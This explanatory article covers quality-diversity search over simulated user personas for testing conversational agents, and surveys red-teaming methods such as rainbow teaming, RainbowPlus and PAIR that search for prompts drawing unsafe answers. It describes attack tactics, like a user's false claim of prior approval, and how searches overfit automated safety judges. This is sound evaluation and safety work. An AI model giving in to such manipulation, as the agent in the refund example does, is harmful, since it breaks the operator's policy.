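# Quality-diversity search over simulated user personas and behaviors

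## What is a simulated user, and why search for many difficult ones?

Quality-diversity search over simulated users is a way to find where a conversational AI agent fails. The agent is a language model that answers customers and can also act for them, for instance by changing a booking. A simulated user is a second program, usually another language model working from a prompt, that plays the human side of the conversation. Developers test agents against simulated users because people are slow and expensive to recruit, and some also train agents on the resulting conversations. Quality-diversity search, a technique from evolutionary computation, looks for a set of strong solutions that differ from one another in chosen respects. Here the solutions are simulated users, each of which should give the agent trouble in a different way.

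### One refund conversation

Suppose a traveller booked an economy ticket three weeks ago and bought no insurance. Her plans have changed, and she asks the airline's agent to cancel her booking and refund her. The agent follows a written policy, such as the one in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. None of these applies, so the agent should refuse.

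The agent acts through tools, which are small programs that read or change the airline's database. One tool looks up a reservation. Another cancels it without checking the policy, so if the agent calls that tool, the traveller gets a refund the airline does not owe her.

The prompt for the simulated traveller has two parts, a task and a persona. The task states her name, her reservation number, what she wants and what she does not know. The persona sets how she behaves throughout the conversation. She might be patient and brief, or hold back details until the agent asks and refuse to take no for an answer. The same task can go with any number of personas.

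In one possible conversation, the traveller asks for a refund, the agent asks for her details and looks up the booking, and she explains that her plans have changed. The agent refuses. She replies that one of its colleagues approved the refund yesterday, and the agent cancels the ticket despite having no record of an approval. She thanks it and ends the conversation. A rollout is one complete conversation like this, ending in a score.

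Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the scoring rule in *τ-bench*, an earlier benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. They wrote each task so that the policy permits only one final state of the database. After the conversation, a program compares the actual database with that state and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. In the refund case, the correct final database still contains the reservation, but the agent has deleted it, so the agent scores 0 regardless of how pleasant the conversation was.

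The rule takes little work to apply and is hard to dispute, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can leave the database in the right state while breaking the policy, for instance by acting without the customer's confirmation. The outcome also varies between attempts at the same task, because both language models choose their words partly at random. In the paper's retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts, but the chance that it would succeed in all of eight attempts at the same task was only about 25%. One failure is therefore weak evidence that a user is difficult, so a tester has to repeat the conversation.

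τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, is the common test bed for work on difficult simulated users. It has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. For each domain it fixes the tasks, the policy, the environment (the database and the tools) and the criteria of success. A researcher can then change the persona and nothing else, and put a change in the agent's success rate down to the user's behaviour. This holds only if the simulated user keeps to its goal and facts, a condition called task integrity. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, and in 13 of them the simulated user made an error that put success out of the agent's reach.

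### How default simulated users differ from people

A language model told only to play a customer tends to be unusually easy to deal with. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and AI assistants, about half on maths tutoring and half on writing documents such as emails and blog posts. When they had GPT-4o play the human side with a plain prompt, it wrote messages that were too long and too polite, and it spelled out its reasoning in a way real students do not. They attribute this to developers training such models to be assistants, not users.

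They also tried giving the simulator a detailed profile of a real participant, covering background, preferences and writing habits. This raised the rank correlation between assistants' ratings with simulated users and their ratings from real people from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. The improvement is partly because people differ so much. In 34 cases, two participants had brought the same maths problem to the same assistant, and in 35.3% of those cases only one of them reached the right answer. A single standard simulated user, even a realistic one, would not have captured this variation.

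The most direct evidence for customer service comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with the same agent against 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its turns were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's turns. Simulators also volunteered details that people withheld, and pushed back less when things went wrong. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. The human participants were paid to act out a script, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from simulators, though the study cannot establish this.

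Zhou and colleagues also found that the people playing customers often disagreed with the automatic score, judging 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successes. Some disagreement is expected, since a customer who gets a forbidden refund has no reason to complain, but a gap this large suggests that not every recorded failure is real.

Programmers who use coding agents are similarly far from the ideal user. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, studied 13,530 sessions in which developers used a commercial coding assistant to change code. They sorted each opening message by whether it described the problem clearly and whether it gave a correct view of the cause. Users who were both clear and correct, the kind most benchmarks simulate, opened only 19.03% of the sessions. In 52.98%, the user described the problem clearly but offered no theory of the cause, so benchmarks overstate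 users' knowledge more than their clarity. Users also change during a session. They stayed clear and correct for five turns in a row in only 0.72% of the sessions.

The simulated user's behavior affects agents' scores. Wu and colleagues ran four agents on 50 tasks, once with a user who was always clear and correct and once with a user whose manner shifted as in the recorded sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards solving the task in fewer turns, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.656 with the clear user to 0.580 with the shifting one. Two other agents also did worse with the shifting user, but Kimi K3 did slightly better, so a user who is harder for one agent need not be harder for another.

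Simulated users can also be too alike, which is a separate problem from being too polite. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that evaluations have repeatedly found a loss of diversity in simulators built on instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. Over a thousand runs, such a simulator produces much the same customer each time.

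### Three ways to get harder users

The simplest remedy is to write personas by hand. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has five, spread over 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. One customer is polite and wants every step explained, another is casual and easily distracted, a third is busy and impatient, a fourth is curious and asks to be taught, and the last is suspicious and demands proof. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench use two personas. The "Easy" one is a patient office administrator who handles a phone well enough, and the "Hard" one is a retired librarian who gets flustered and fears that restarting her phone will erase the photos of her grandchildren. *CAST* (2026) describes a larger effort, τ-trait, which adds personas to 218 tasks in four domains.

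Hand-written personas are easy to inspect, and testing every agent with the same ones makes comparisons fair. But they depend on their author's guess about what is hard. Barres and colleagues found that agents did better with the Easy persona than with the Hard one, as intended, but when the simulator had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the Hard one, or worse. A persona like the librarian also combines age, anxiety, reticence and technical ignorance, so when an agent fails with her, we can't tell which of these caused the failure. A fixed list also can't adapt to the agent being tested. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a genetic search for user behaviour that makes a particular agent fail. The strategies it found were largely specific to the agent, and the paper concludes that a fixed set of difficult users is unlikely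 to expose a given agent's weaknesses.

That genetic search is an example of another approach, in which a program looks for the user that hurts the agent's performance most. A search or trained model with this single aim is called a single-objective adversary. It adapts to the agent and doesn't require a theory of what makes a customer difficult, but it tends to return many versions of the same trick.

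The reason lies in the objective. Suppose the adversary produces user *u* with probability *p(u)*, and the agent fails with that user at a rate *f(u)*. The adversary's score is then the average failure rate:

average = Σ *p(u)* · *f(u)*

Suppose the agent fails 90% of the time with a traveller who falsely claims an earlier approval, 80% of the time with one who pleads a family emergency, and 60% of the time with one who buries the request in a long, confusing story. An adversary that produces all three equally often scores about 0.77, while one that produces only the false approval scores 0.9. Replacing any false approval with an emergency lowers the adversary's score, even though the emergency may expose a different fault in the agent. If two tricks worked equally well, the adversary would score the same whether it kept both or only one.

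The way adversaries learn makes this worse. Training makes a successful user more likely to come up again, so the adversary tries other users less often and is less likely to find others that work. A search that edits its best prompts has a similar problem, because the edited copies keep the same trick. After a long run, the developer may have two hundred simulated travellers who mention an approval from a supervisor, from last night's chat or from an email they can no longer find. Together they expose only one distinct weakness, meaning one cause of failure that needs its own repair.

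Most of the evidence for this narrowing comes from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes how an attacker trained to maximize its expected reward ends up repeating a single successful attack. In the comparisons in *Active Attacks* (2025), attackers that also received a bonus for novelty still converged on one category of harm. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that an attacker can earn such a bonus by rewording a few strategies it already has. Repeatedly updating the defending model doesn't seem to be enough either, since in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) such updates delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

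These experiments used hostile prompts rather than customers with ordinary requests, and a long conversation leaves more room for variety, so the results may not carry over to simulated users. The genetic search over user behaviour found several families of strategy, but these came from pooling results across different agents and datasets, so they do not show that any single run was varied. The argument from the objective does carry over, because an average failure rate does not reward a search for finding a second kind of user.

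The remaining approach is to search directly for a varied set of simulated users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this on τ²-bench and other benchmarks, changing only the persona text and keeping the task, environment and success criteria fixed. It searches for users who resemble real people and cover the range of their behaviour. Other methods search for users who make the agent fail, as rainbow teaming did earlier with single prompts.

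### Fitness, descriptors and the archive

Quality-diversity search needs two kinds of information about each solution, its fitness and its descriptors. Fitness is the number the search maximizes. For a simulated user, it is usually how often the agent fails. If a traveller gets her forbidden refund in three rollouts out of four, her fitness is 0.75. Descriptors are recorded features that determine which other solutions she competes with, and no descriptor value counts as better than another. For the refund task, a developer might choose the traveller's manner and her tactic as the two descriptors.

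The possible values of the descriptors form a grid, called the archive. Each cell of the grid holds at most one user, called its elite, which is the fittest found so far with that cell's combination of features. The table shows an invented archive for the refund task, with the fitness of each elite over four rollouts.

| Manner | Plain request | Claims an earlier approval | Pleads a family emergency |
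|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Impatient | 0.25 | 1.00 | empty |
| Hostile | empty | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Suppose the search produces another patient traveller who claims an earlier approval, and the agent fails with her in two of four rollouts. The search discards her because her fitness of 0.50 is below the 0.75 of the elite in her cell. The hostile traveller with the family emergency also has a fitness of 0.50, but the search keeps her because she competes only with other hostile travellers who plead an emergency. A single-objective adversary would have dropped her in favour of the impatient traveller who scores 1.00. An elite need not be difficult. The patient traveller with the plain request has never made the agent fail, and she keeps her place only because nobody with the same features has scored higher.

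Seven of the nine cells are filled, so the archive coverage is 78%. Coverage does not measure the share of the agent's weaknesses that the search has found. For example, all three travellers who claim an earlier approval may succeed because the agent acts on approvals it has no record of, and one fix could bring the whole column down to zero.

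## How does MAP-Elites work, and how did rainbow teaming apply it to language models?

The standard way to fill an archive like this one is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune presented it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) for problems such as robot design, where an engineer may want to know the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. In 2024, rainbow teaming applied the algorithm to language models, with written prompts in place of robots.

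### The algorithm

The developer chooses a fitness measure and the descriptors, and divides each descriptor into categories or ranges. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Generate some solutions at random, test each one, and place it in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several fall into the same cell, keep only the fittest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random. Its elite becomes the parent.
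3. Make a copy of the parent with a random change (a mutation). Some versions combine two parents instead.
4. Test the new solution and record its fitness and descriptors.
5. Look up the cell that matches those descriptors. If the cell is empty, the new solution moves in. Otherwise it replaces the elite only if it is fitter.
6. Go back to picking a parent, and stop when the budget for tests runs out.

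A new solution *x′* with fitness *f(x′)* and descriptors *b(x′)* enters the archive *M* if the cell *M[b(x′)]* is empty or if *f(x′)* > *f(M[b(x′)])*. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that most quality-diversity algorithms share this basic structure and differ only in how they turn a parent into a new solution.

The search picks each parent at random from the filled cells, with equal probability and regardless of fitness. A traveller who rarely causes the agent trouble is therefore as likely to be chosen as one who always does. This keeps the search from using its whole budget on variations of its most successful strategy, as a single-objective adversary tends to.

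The algorithm also has to test a solution before assigning it to a cell, because nobody knows in advance which cell a changed copy will belong in. Mouret and Clune remark that if one could step directly from cell to cell, MAP-Elites would be unnecessary, since one could search every cell in turn. Similarly, a developer can edit a simulated user's persona text, but has to run the conversation to find out whether the traveller is angry.

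Some cells may stay empty however long the search runs, and an empty cell does not show why. Either no solution has that combination of features, as when a robot cannot physically have both that height and that weight, or one exists and the search has failed to find it.

### A small invented run

Suppose a developer runs MAP-Elites on the refund task with two descriptors. The first, disclosure, is how much of her story the traveller tells (full, partial or withheld). The second is her manner (calm, hurried or angry). Fitness is the share of ten rollouts in which the agent fails. The numbers in this example are made up.

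The run starts with two random personas, both travellers. One is calm and explains everything at once, and the agent fails in one of ten rollouts. The other is hurried and explains only part of her situation, and the agent fails in four of ten. Both personas go into empty cells.

The algorithm picks the calm traveller as a parent and rewrites her persona. The new traveller is angry and withholds her reasons. She scores 0.3 and fills a third cell. Next the algorithm happens to pick the angry traveller, and the rewrite produces a hurried, partly forthcoming traveller with a fitness of 0.6. Her cell is already occupied, so she replaces the traveller there, who scored 0.4. A final rewrite of the calm traveller is still calm and open but never makes the agent fail, so the algorithm discards it.

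| Disclosure | Calm | Hurried | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.1 | empty | empty |
| Partial | empty | 0.6 (replaced 0.4) | empty |
| Withheld | empty | empty | 0.3 |

Three of the nine cells are filled, so archive coverage is 3/9, or 33%. Researchers usually report a second number beside it, the QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, used to compare algorithms of this kind. It is the summed fitness of all the elites:

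QD-score = Σ *f*(elite), over all filled cells = 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.0

An empty cell counts as zero (*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2020), so the QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell or improves a filled one. Replacing the 0.4 with the 0.6 raised the QD-score from 0.8 to 1.0 and left coverage unchanged. The two numbers are best read together, because a single elite who made the agent fail every time would also give a QD-score of 1.0, but with coverage of only 1/9.

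A single-objective search that tested the same five travellers would keep only the one that scored 0.6, so the developer would not learn that an angry, secretive traveller also causes trouble in three out of ten conversations.

The replacement in the middle of the grid may be due to chance, since the newcomer caused six failures to the previous elite's four. If both travellers really made the agent fail half the time, the newcomer would still lead by two or more in about one of every four such comparisons. Basic MAP-Elites treats each measurement as exact, so when test outcomes are partly random, some elites hold their cells by luck.

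### Why weak solutions are worth keeping

MAP-Elites stores even a traveller with a fitness of 0.1 because a weak solution in one cell may be a small change away from a strong solution in another. In the invented run, the traveller at 0.6 descends from the angry one at 0.3. A search that kept only its best user so far would have dropped the angry one for the user at 0.4, and might never have reached the one at 0.6.

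Mouret and Clune found some evidence for this. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image contained a target pattern in both its left and right halves. The descriptors were a network's connection cost and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate parts. They compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for accuracy, an older quality-diversity method and random sampling, giving each method the same number of tests.

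To compare the algorithms fairly, Mouret and Clune sorted every network that each one had tested into the same grid and kept the best one per cell. This counted every network a single-objective search had tried, not just its final answer. Over 20 runs each, MAP-Elites filled the most cells, followed by random sampling and then the accuracy-only search. MAP-Elites also found the most accurate single network, even though the accuracy-only search optimized for nothing but accuracy. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four elites, the lines of descent often passed through many regions of the grid. However, they called the paper a preliminary draft and warned that the data might change.

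A mathematical argument also supports competition within cells. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps the same number of solutions but lets each new one replace the worst in the whole collection. The algorithms were otherwise identical, so any difference in performance comes from competition within cells. One of their problems is to choose a limited number of items with the greatest joint value, where an item adds less value to a larger set. MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value in an expected time that grows moderately with problem size. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time to reach even about half of the best possible value.

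The descriptor in this proof is the number of items chosen, which suits the problem unusually well because adding an item to a good set of four can produce a good set of five. Descriptors such as a customer's manner have no such order. The proof therefore shows that keeping weaker solutions can help a search succeed where it would otherwise fail, but experiments are needed to find out whether this holds for simulated users.

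### Rainbow teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues used MAP-Elites in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) to find prompts that draw unsafe answers from language models. Each solution is a single message, not a user who holds a conversation, and the models they attacked are now several generations old. But they had to work out how to mutate, compare and sort pieces of text, which every search over personas also requires.

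Rainbow Teaming uses language models to mutate and compare prompts. To produce a new prompt, the algorithm picks a parent prompt from the archive at random and separately picks a cell for the new prompt. One model, the mutator, rewrites the parent to fit that cell, making one change for each descriptor. The algorithm drops the result if its wording is too close to the parent's. Otherwise, the target model, which is the one under attack, answers the new prompt. A judge model then compares this answer with the target's answer to the cell's current elite, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

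The simplest difference between rainbow teaming and the original MAP-Elites algorithm is that rainbow teaming uses a language model to mutate prompts. Adding random noise to a robot's dimensions gives another robot, but randomly changing the letters of a prompt mostly produces gibberish. A language model can rewrite the prompt and keep it readable.

A larger change is that the mutator receives the destination cell before it writes. The new prompt's label is then a prescribed descriptor, which the mutator is instructed to match and the algorithm assumes it has matched. In the original MAP-Elites, the label is a measured descriptor, computed from the solution itself. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for prescribing the descriptor. They no longer need a classifier to sort prompts into cells, and such classifiers make mistakes. Without an assigned cell, the mutator may favour some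 categories and neglect others entirely. Choosing the destination also lets the algorithm direct effort to where the archive is weak.

This shortcut can leave a prompt in a cell where it does not belong. The experiments included a partial check. One of the two graders, a safety classifier called Llama Guard, counted an attack as a success only if the answer fell under the kind of harm named in the cell's label, and it still passed 95% of the prompts against the smallest Llama 2 model. Neither grader checked the other descriptor, the style of attack. A search over personas that used the same shortcut could put a merely curt traveller in the cell for angry ones, and the developer would draw the wrong conclusion about anger.

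The algorithm favours weak cells when it chooses a destination because there is little to gain from improving a cell that already holds an effective prompt. Each cell's weight is proportional to exp(−*F*/*t*), where *F* is the cell's fitness and *t* sets how strong the preference is. Rainbow Teaming used a *t* of 0.1, which makes a cell with a fitness of 0.5 about 150 times as likely to be chosen as a cell with a fitness of 1. The parent still comes from anywhere in the archive, so the algorithm can adapt strong prompts to weak cells.

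### Why the judge compares in pairs

MAP-Elites needs a numerical score for each solution. Rainbow Teaming instead has a language model judge compare two answers, partly because earlier work had found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. The judge votes several times and sees the answers in both orders, since language models tend to favor an answer because of its position.

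They also had a reason specific to search. Automatic graders make mistakes, and a search that runs for thousands of steps will find prompts that the grader wrongly scores highly. If the score has a maximum, the cell also stops improving once its elite reaches it, because no new prompt can score higher.

Rainbow Teaming tested this by replacing the judge with Llama Guard's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The resulting archives scored higher than the judge's under Llama Guard but lower under GPT-4, which had played no part in the search, so the search had partly overfitted to Llama Guard's scoring. It also almost stopped updating the archive once the scores reached their ceiling, while the judge-based version kept replacing elites.

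A drawback of pairwise judging is that it shows only which of two prompts is more effective, so an archive built this way has no fitness values to sum into a QD-score. Samvelyan and colleagues still had to compute Llama Guard's probability to know which cells were weak, but they did not use it to choose which prompt to keep.

### Copies in different cells

The categories of an archive can overlap, so slight rewordings of one very effective prompt could occupy many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore compared each new prompt with its parent using BLEU, which scores overlap in wording from 0 to 1, and dropped any prompt that scored above 0.6. This removed about 24% of the mutated prompts.

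They then ran the search again without the filter. The success rate, the usual measure of an archive, rose from 92% to 99%. But the average overlap between prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search had reused its most effective prompts across the grid.

This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for anyone counting weaknesses. Both archives covered the same categories, but the one with more successes had less variety. Coverage and success rate don't show the difference, because both count every cell as a separate discovery. The filter is a modest safeguard, since it compares a prompt only with its parent, and unrelated prompts may still resemble each other. Because it compares wording, prompts with few words in common may also still exploit the same fault. Samvelyan and colleagues add that near-copies still have some value, since a prompt that works in every category points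 to a failure unrelated to the categories.

### What rainbow teaming found

The main archive had ten kinds of harm on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other, so a full grid held 100 prompts. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the results are averages over three runs. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained a model on the prompts they had found. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that rainbow teaming helped to evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

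The reliability of the automatic grading depends on the domain. Four authors graded 100 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4 in 81% of cases, about as often as they agreed with one another (83%). But in a search for prompts that elicit help with cyberattacks, the automatic grader counted every prompt as a success against all four target models, while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%.

The success rates also depend on the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the success rate against the small Llama 2 model, as judged by GPT-4, from 92% to 51%. Meta had withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

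A run takes a lot of computing. Each iteration needs two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so 2,000 iterations need 14,000 calls. Each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so the models produce more than 200,000 outputs to build an archive of 100 prompts. A search over simulated users would need even more computing, because each answer from the target would become a whole conversation.

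Samvelyan and colleagues tested two parts of the method by removing each in turn. One version ignored the archive and wrote every new prompt from scratch. Another took parents from the archive but rewrote each prompt only for the cell it already occupied. Both had lower success rates against Llama 2 than the full method. This supports the idea of stepping stones, since the search did better when it could reuse earlier prompts and adapt them for other cells.

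Reuse also helped in a separate experiment with trivia questions, which searched for questions that a small Llama 2 model answers wrongly and a larger one answers better. The archive's three descriptors were topic, question word and length. With reuse, the search filled 97% of the cells and reached a mean fitness of 0.91. Writing every question from scratch filled 90% of the cells, reached a mean fitness of 0.79 and produced more repetitive questions. Here, too, a filled cell need not hold a successful question. If the small model answered a question correctly and the question's cell was empty, the algorithm still stored it, with a fitness of 0.1, because it might lead to a better one.

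These experiments do not show whether a quality-diversity search finds more than a single-objective one, because both reduced versions also searched for variety. They still had to fill the same grid with the same categories.

### The comparison with PAIR

PAIR (Chao et al., 2023) is the closest the paper has to an outside baseline. In PAIR, one language model attacks another, revising its prompt after each failure, and works on one harmful request at a time. Samvelyan and colleagues used rainbow teaming to write 1,000 prompts for the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, ten for each. They ran PAIR with the same attacker model and let it write 2,000 prompts. The target answered each prompt four times, and one harmful answer was enough to count as a success.

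| | PAIR, same attacking model | Rainbow teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful prompts, benchmark's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Requests with a success, benchmark's classifier | 1 | 7 |
| Successful prompts, Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Requests with a success, Llama Guard | 11 | 41 |
| Overlap between prompts (lower means more varied) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow teaming did better than PAIR in every comparison with half as many prompts, but the size of its advantage is harder to determine because it depends on the classifier. By Llama Guard's count, rainbow teaming succeeded on 41 of the 100 requests and PAIR on 11. By the benchmark's own classifier, rainbow teaming succeeded on 7 and PAIR on 1. The original version of PAIR, which uses a different attacking model, had succeeded on 4 by that classifier, only slightly fewer than rainbow teaming.

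The success rates are also far below the 92% of the main experiment, where any unsafe answer counted as a success. Here, a prompt had to draw a specific unsafe answer. Samvelyan and colleagues say the method is less suited to a specific target because it searches broadly.

PAIR is also an imperfect stand-in for a single-objective adversary. It attacks each request separately, so the benchmark forces it to cover 100 different goals instead of settling on the easiest one. However, it has no incentive to vary its approach within a goal and no way to carry a success from one goal to another. Rainbow teaming has both, and it also uses examples its developers wrote by hand for each style of attack. Some of its lead may come from those examples rather than the archive. The paper doesn't include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which would have been harder to beat.

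### RainbowPlus and larger cells

Each cell holds one prompt, so a 10 × 10 grid can return at most 100, and the algorithm discards every prompt that loses a comparison. Pugh and colleagues had noticed a related problem in MAP-Elites, which is that a cell that keeps only its best solution may get stuck if every route to a better one leads through a worse one. They proposed a version with a second slot in each cell, where a less fit solution had a 30% chance of surviving.

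*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit on prompts per cell. Its archive accepts every prompt whose fitness exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the experiments, without displacing existing ones. Pairwise judging would then require many comparisons, such as 1,000 for a batch of 20 new prompts in a cell that already holds 50. *RainbowPlus* therefore went back to a score, the probability that a judge model labels the target's answer unsafe, which requires only one judgement per new prompt however full the cell is. The mutator also writes many candidates for a cell at once instead of one.

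Pugh and colleagues wanted to protect weak solutions, but RainbowPlus's threshold keeps them out of the archive, except among the prompts that start it. In the invented run above, the threshold would have rejected the angry traveller at 0.3, even though its rewritten copy reached 0.6.

After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, RainbowPlus had collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for rainbow teaming. To make the archives comparable, Dang and colleagues also tested only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. On one set of starting prompts, 95.55% of RainbowPlus's prompts succeeded, compared with 54.36% of rainbow teaming's. On Gemma 2 9B, with another set, the rates were 89.04% and 2.84%. RainbowPlus ran faster than rainbow teaming against two of the four targets and slower against the other two.

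Dang and colleagues ran rainbow teaming themselves, with a much smaller mutator than the original and different targets, so their figures here do not contradict the earlier 92%. The figures do suggest that the original method depends heavily on which models it uses.

Using a score again also brings back a risk that Samvelyan and colleagues had found, which is that the search can favor prompts that the judge scores highly even if they don't work as attacks. Dang and colleagues graded the final prompts with a separate, larger model, but that model belongs to the same Llama Guard family as the judge used in the search and may share some of its mistakes.

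Having a hundred times as many prompts does not mean having found a hundred times as many weaknesses. Dang and colleagues report that the wording was about as varied as with rainbow teaming, but they measured only the best prompt from each cell because comparing all 10,000 was too slow. It is therefore unknown how varied the other prompts are, which are the ones the larger cells added.

The QD-score has a similar flaw when a cell can hold more than one solution. Ten near-copies of the hurried traveller, each with a fitness of 0.6, would add up to 6.0, six times the score of the whole invented archive. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) identifies this problem in algorithms without a fixed grid, where the sum can reward clusters of good solutions. To correct for it, the paper places all the solutions on an ordinary grid before scoring them. If only the best solution in each cell counts, the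 ten copies contribute 0.6.

### Different models, different weak cells

An archive also shows where on the grid a model is weak, which a single success rate does not. In the ICLR workshop paper *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites against three models from 2024. The archive sorted attacks by strategy and by how they encoded the request. The highest fitness was 0.8 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Mitra found these peaks in different parts of the grid. Someone who saw only the top scores would have thought these two models were equally weak and might have given both the same fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted every strategy better, with a maximum of 0.4.

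Samvelyan and colleagues had found something similar when they tested each model's archive on the other models. On average, prompts were about half as successful against a new model as against the original target, but the rate varied widely between pairs of models. Of the prompts found against Llama 2, 64% also worked on Mistral 7B, while only 1% of those found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2. A search against an easily fooled model can thus fill its grid with prompts that reveal almost nothing about a more robust one, so a developer who wants to know where a particular agent fails has to run the search against that agent.

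## How can the search be set up for a user in a conversation?

To fill an archive with simulated users, a developer must decide which part of the user the search may change, which features sort users into cells, and what counts as a failure by the agent.

### What the search changes

The simplest option is to change the persona text. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang et al., 2026) does this with TIPER, a search for personas that make a particular agent fail. The persona has its own block in the simulated user's prompt and contains no names, dates or order numbers, so it can be used with any task in the domain. To produce a new persona, a language model reads some recent conversations, picks one behavior that seems to cause the agent trouble and rewrites the text to bring out that behavior. Before any new conversation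 takes place, one filter rejects personas that are unclear or specific to one task, and a second rejects near-copies of any earlier proposal. The second filter is stricter than the one in rainbow teaming, which compares a proposal only with its parent.

A persona can also start as a list of numbers that a template turns into text. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) describe users this way in *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* to generate test conversations at PayPal. Their format would suit an evolutionary search, though they did not run one, because adding a little random noise to the numbers gives another usable persona. But their template describes each trait to the language model only as low, medium or high. With their default amount of noise, about 15% of traits move into a different category, and the other changes don't affect the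 prompt.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* evolves a Python program that writes personas. A mutation to the program changes a whole group of simulated users, so the search has to score and compare groups.

A persona is a poor way to control timing. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with simulated users in emotionally and ethically difficult situations. In pilot runs with only a persona, some users turned hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat throughout. Deng and colleagues therefore added a schedule that divides the conversation into five equal parts. The user begins tentatively, distances herself from responsibility, expresses blame or frustration, challenges the assistant directly and finally restates her position wearily. They wrote this schedule by hand, but a search could vary it. For the refund task, it might have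 the traveller mention her supposed approval in the first message, or only after two refusals.

A turn-by-turn policy can choose each move in response to what the agent has just said. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) gives the simulator one of six directives before each turn. Over ten turns, six directives allow about 60 million sequences, far more than a search can explore within its budget. Personas are also easier for a developer to read and reuse on other tasks. A policy is worth the extra effort mainly when the developer suspects that the order of events matters.

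### Four kinds of descriptor

Whatever the search changes, it needs descriptors to sort the results, and these fall into four kinds. "Persona" has a narrower meaning in this list than elsewhere, because the full persona text usually covers style and tactics too.

| Kind | What it records | Example from the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Lasting traits of the user, such as age, knowledge or patience | A nervous first-time flyer |
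| Goal | What the user is trying to get | A full refund |
| Communication style | How she words her messages and how much she puts in each | Short messages with one fact at a time |
| Tactic | What she does to get her way | Claims an earlier approval |

The kinds overlap. An impatient traveller tends to write short messages, so most users in a grid of patience against message length would fall along one diagonal. A traveller may withhold her reasons out of habit, which is style, or to avoid a refusal, which is a tactic, and the transcript can look the same either way. Goals also limit tactics. A customer who only wants to know the baggage allowance has no reason to plead a family emergency, so the cell for that combination will stay empty or hold an implausible user.

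Published schemas mix the four kinds in different proportions. Khedar and colleagues use 23 dimensions, most of which fall under persona in the table. Six are categories, such as country, age bracket and device. Twelve are behavioral traits on a scale from 0 to 1, including patience, assertiveness, verbosity and digital literacy. Each trait starts from a value in one of eight named profiles, and the program adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The remaining five are emotional states, which depend partly on the goal. For example, if the user's goal is to dispute a charge, the program raises her frustration by 0.25 and lowers her trust by 0.20. A separate setting controls whether her opening request is simple, medium, complex or deliberately vague.

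Even with three levels per trait, this schema allows about 6 trillion combinations. An archive can use only a few dimensions as descriptors, and the others have to vary freely within each cell.

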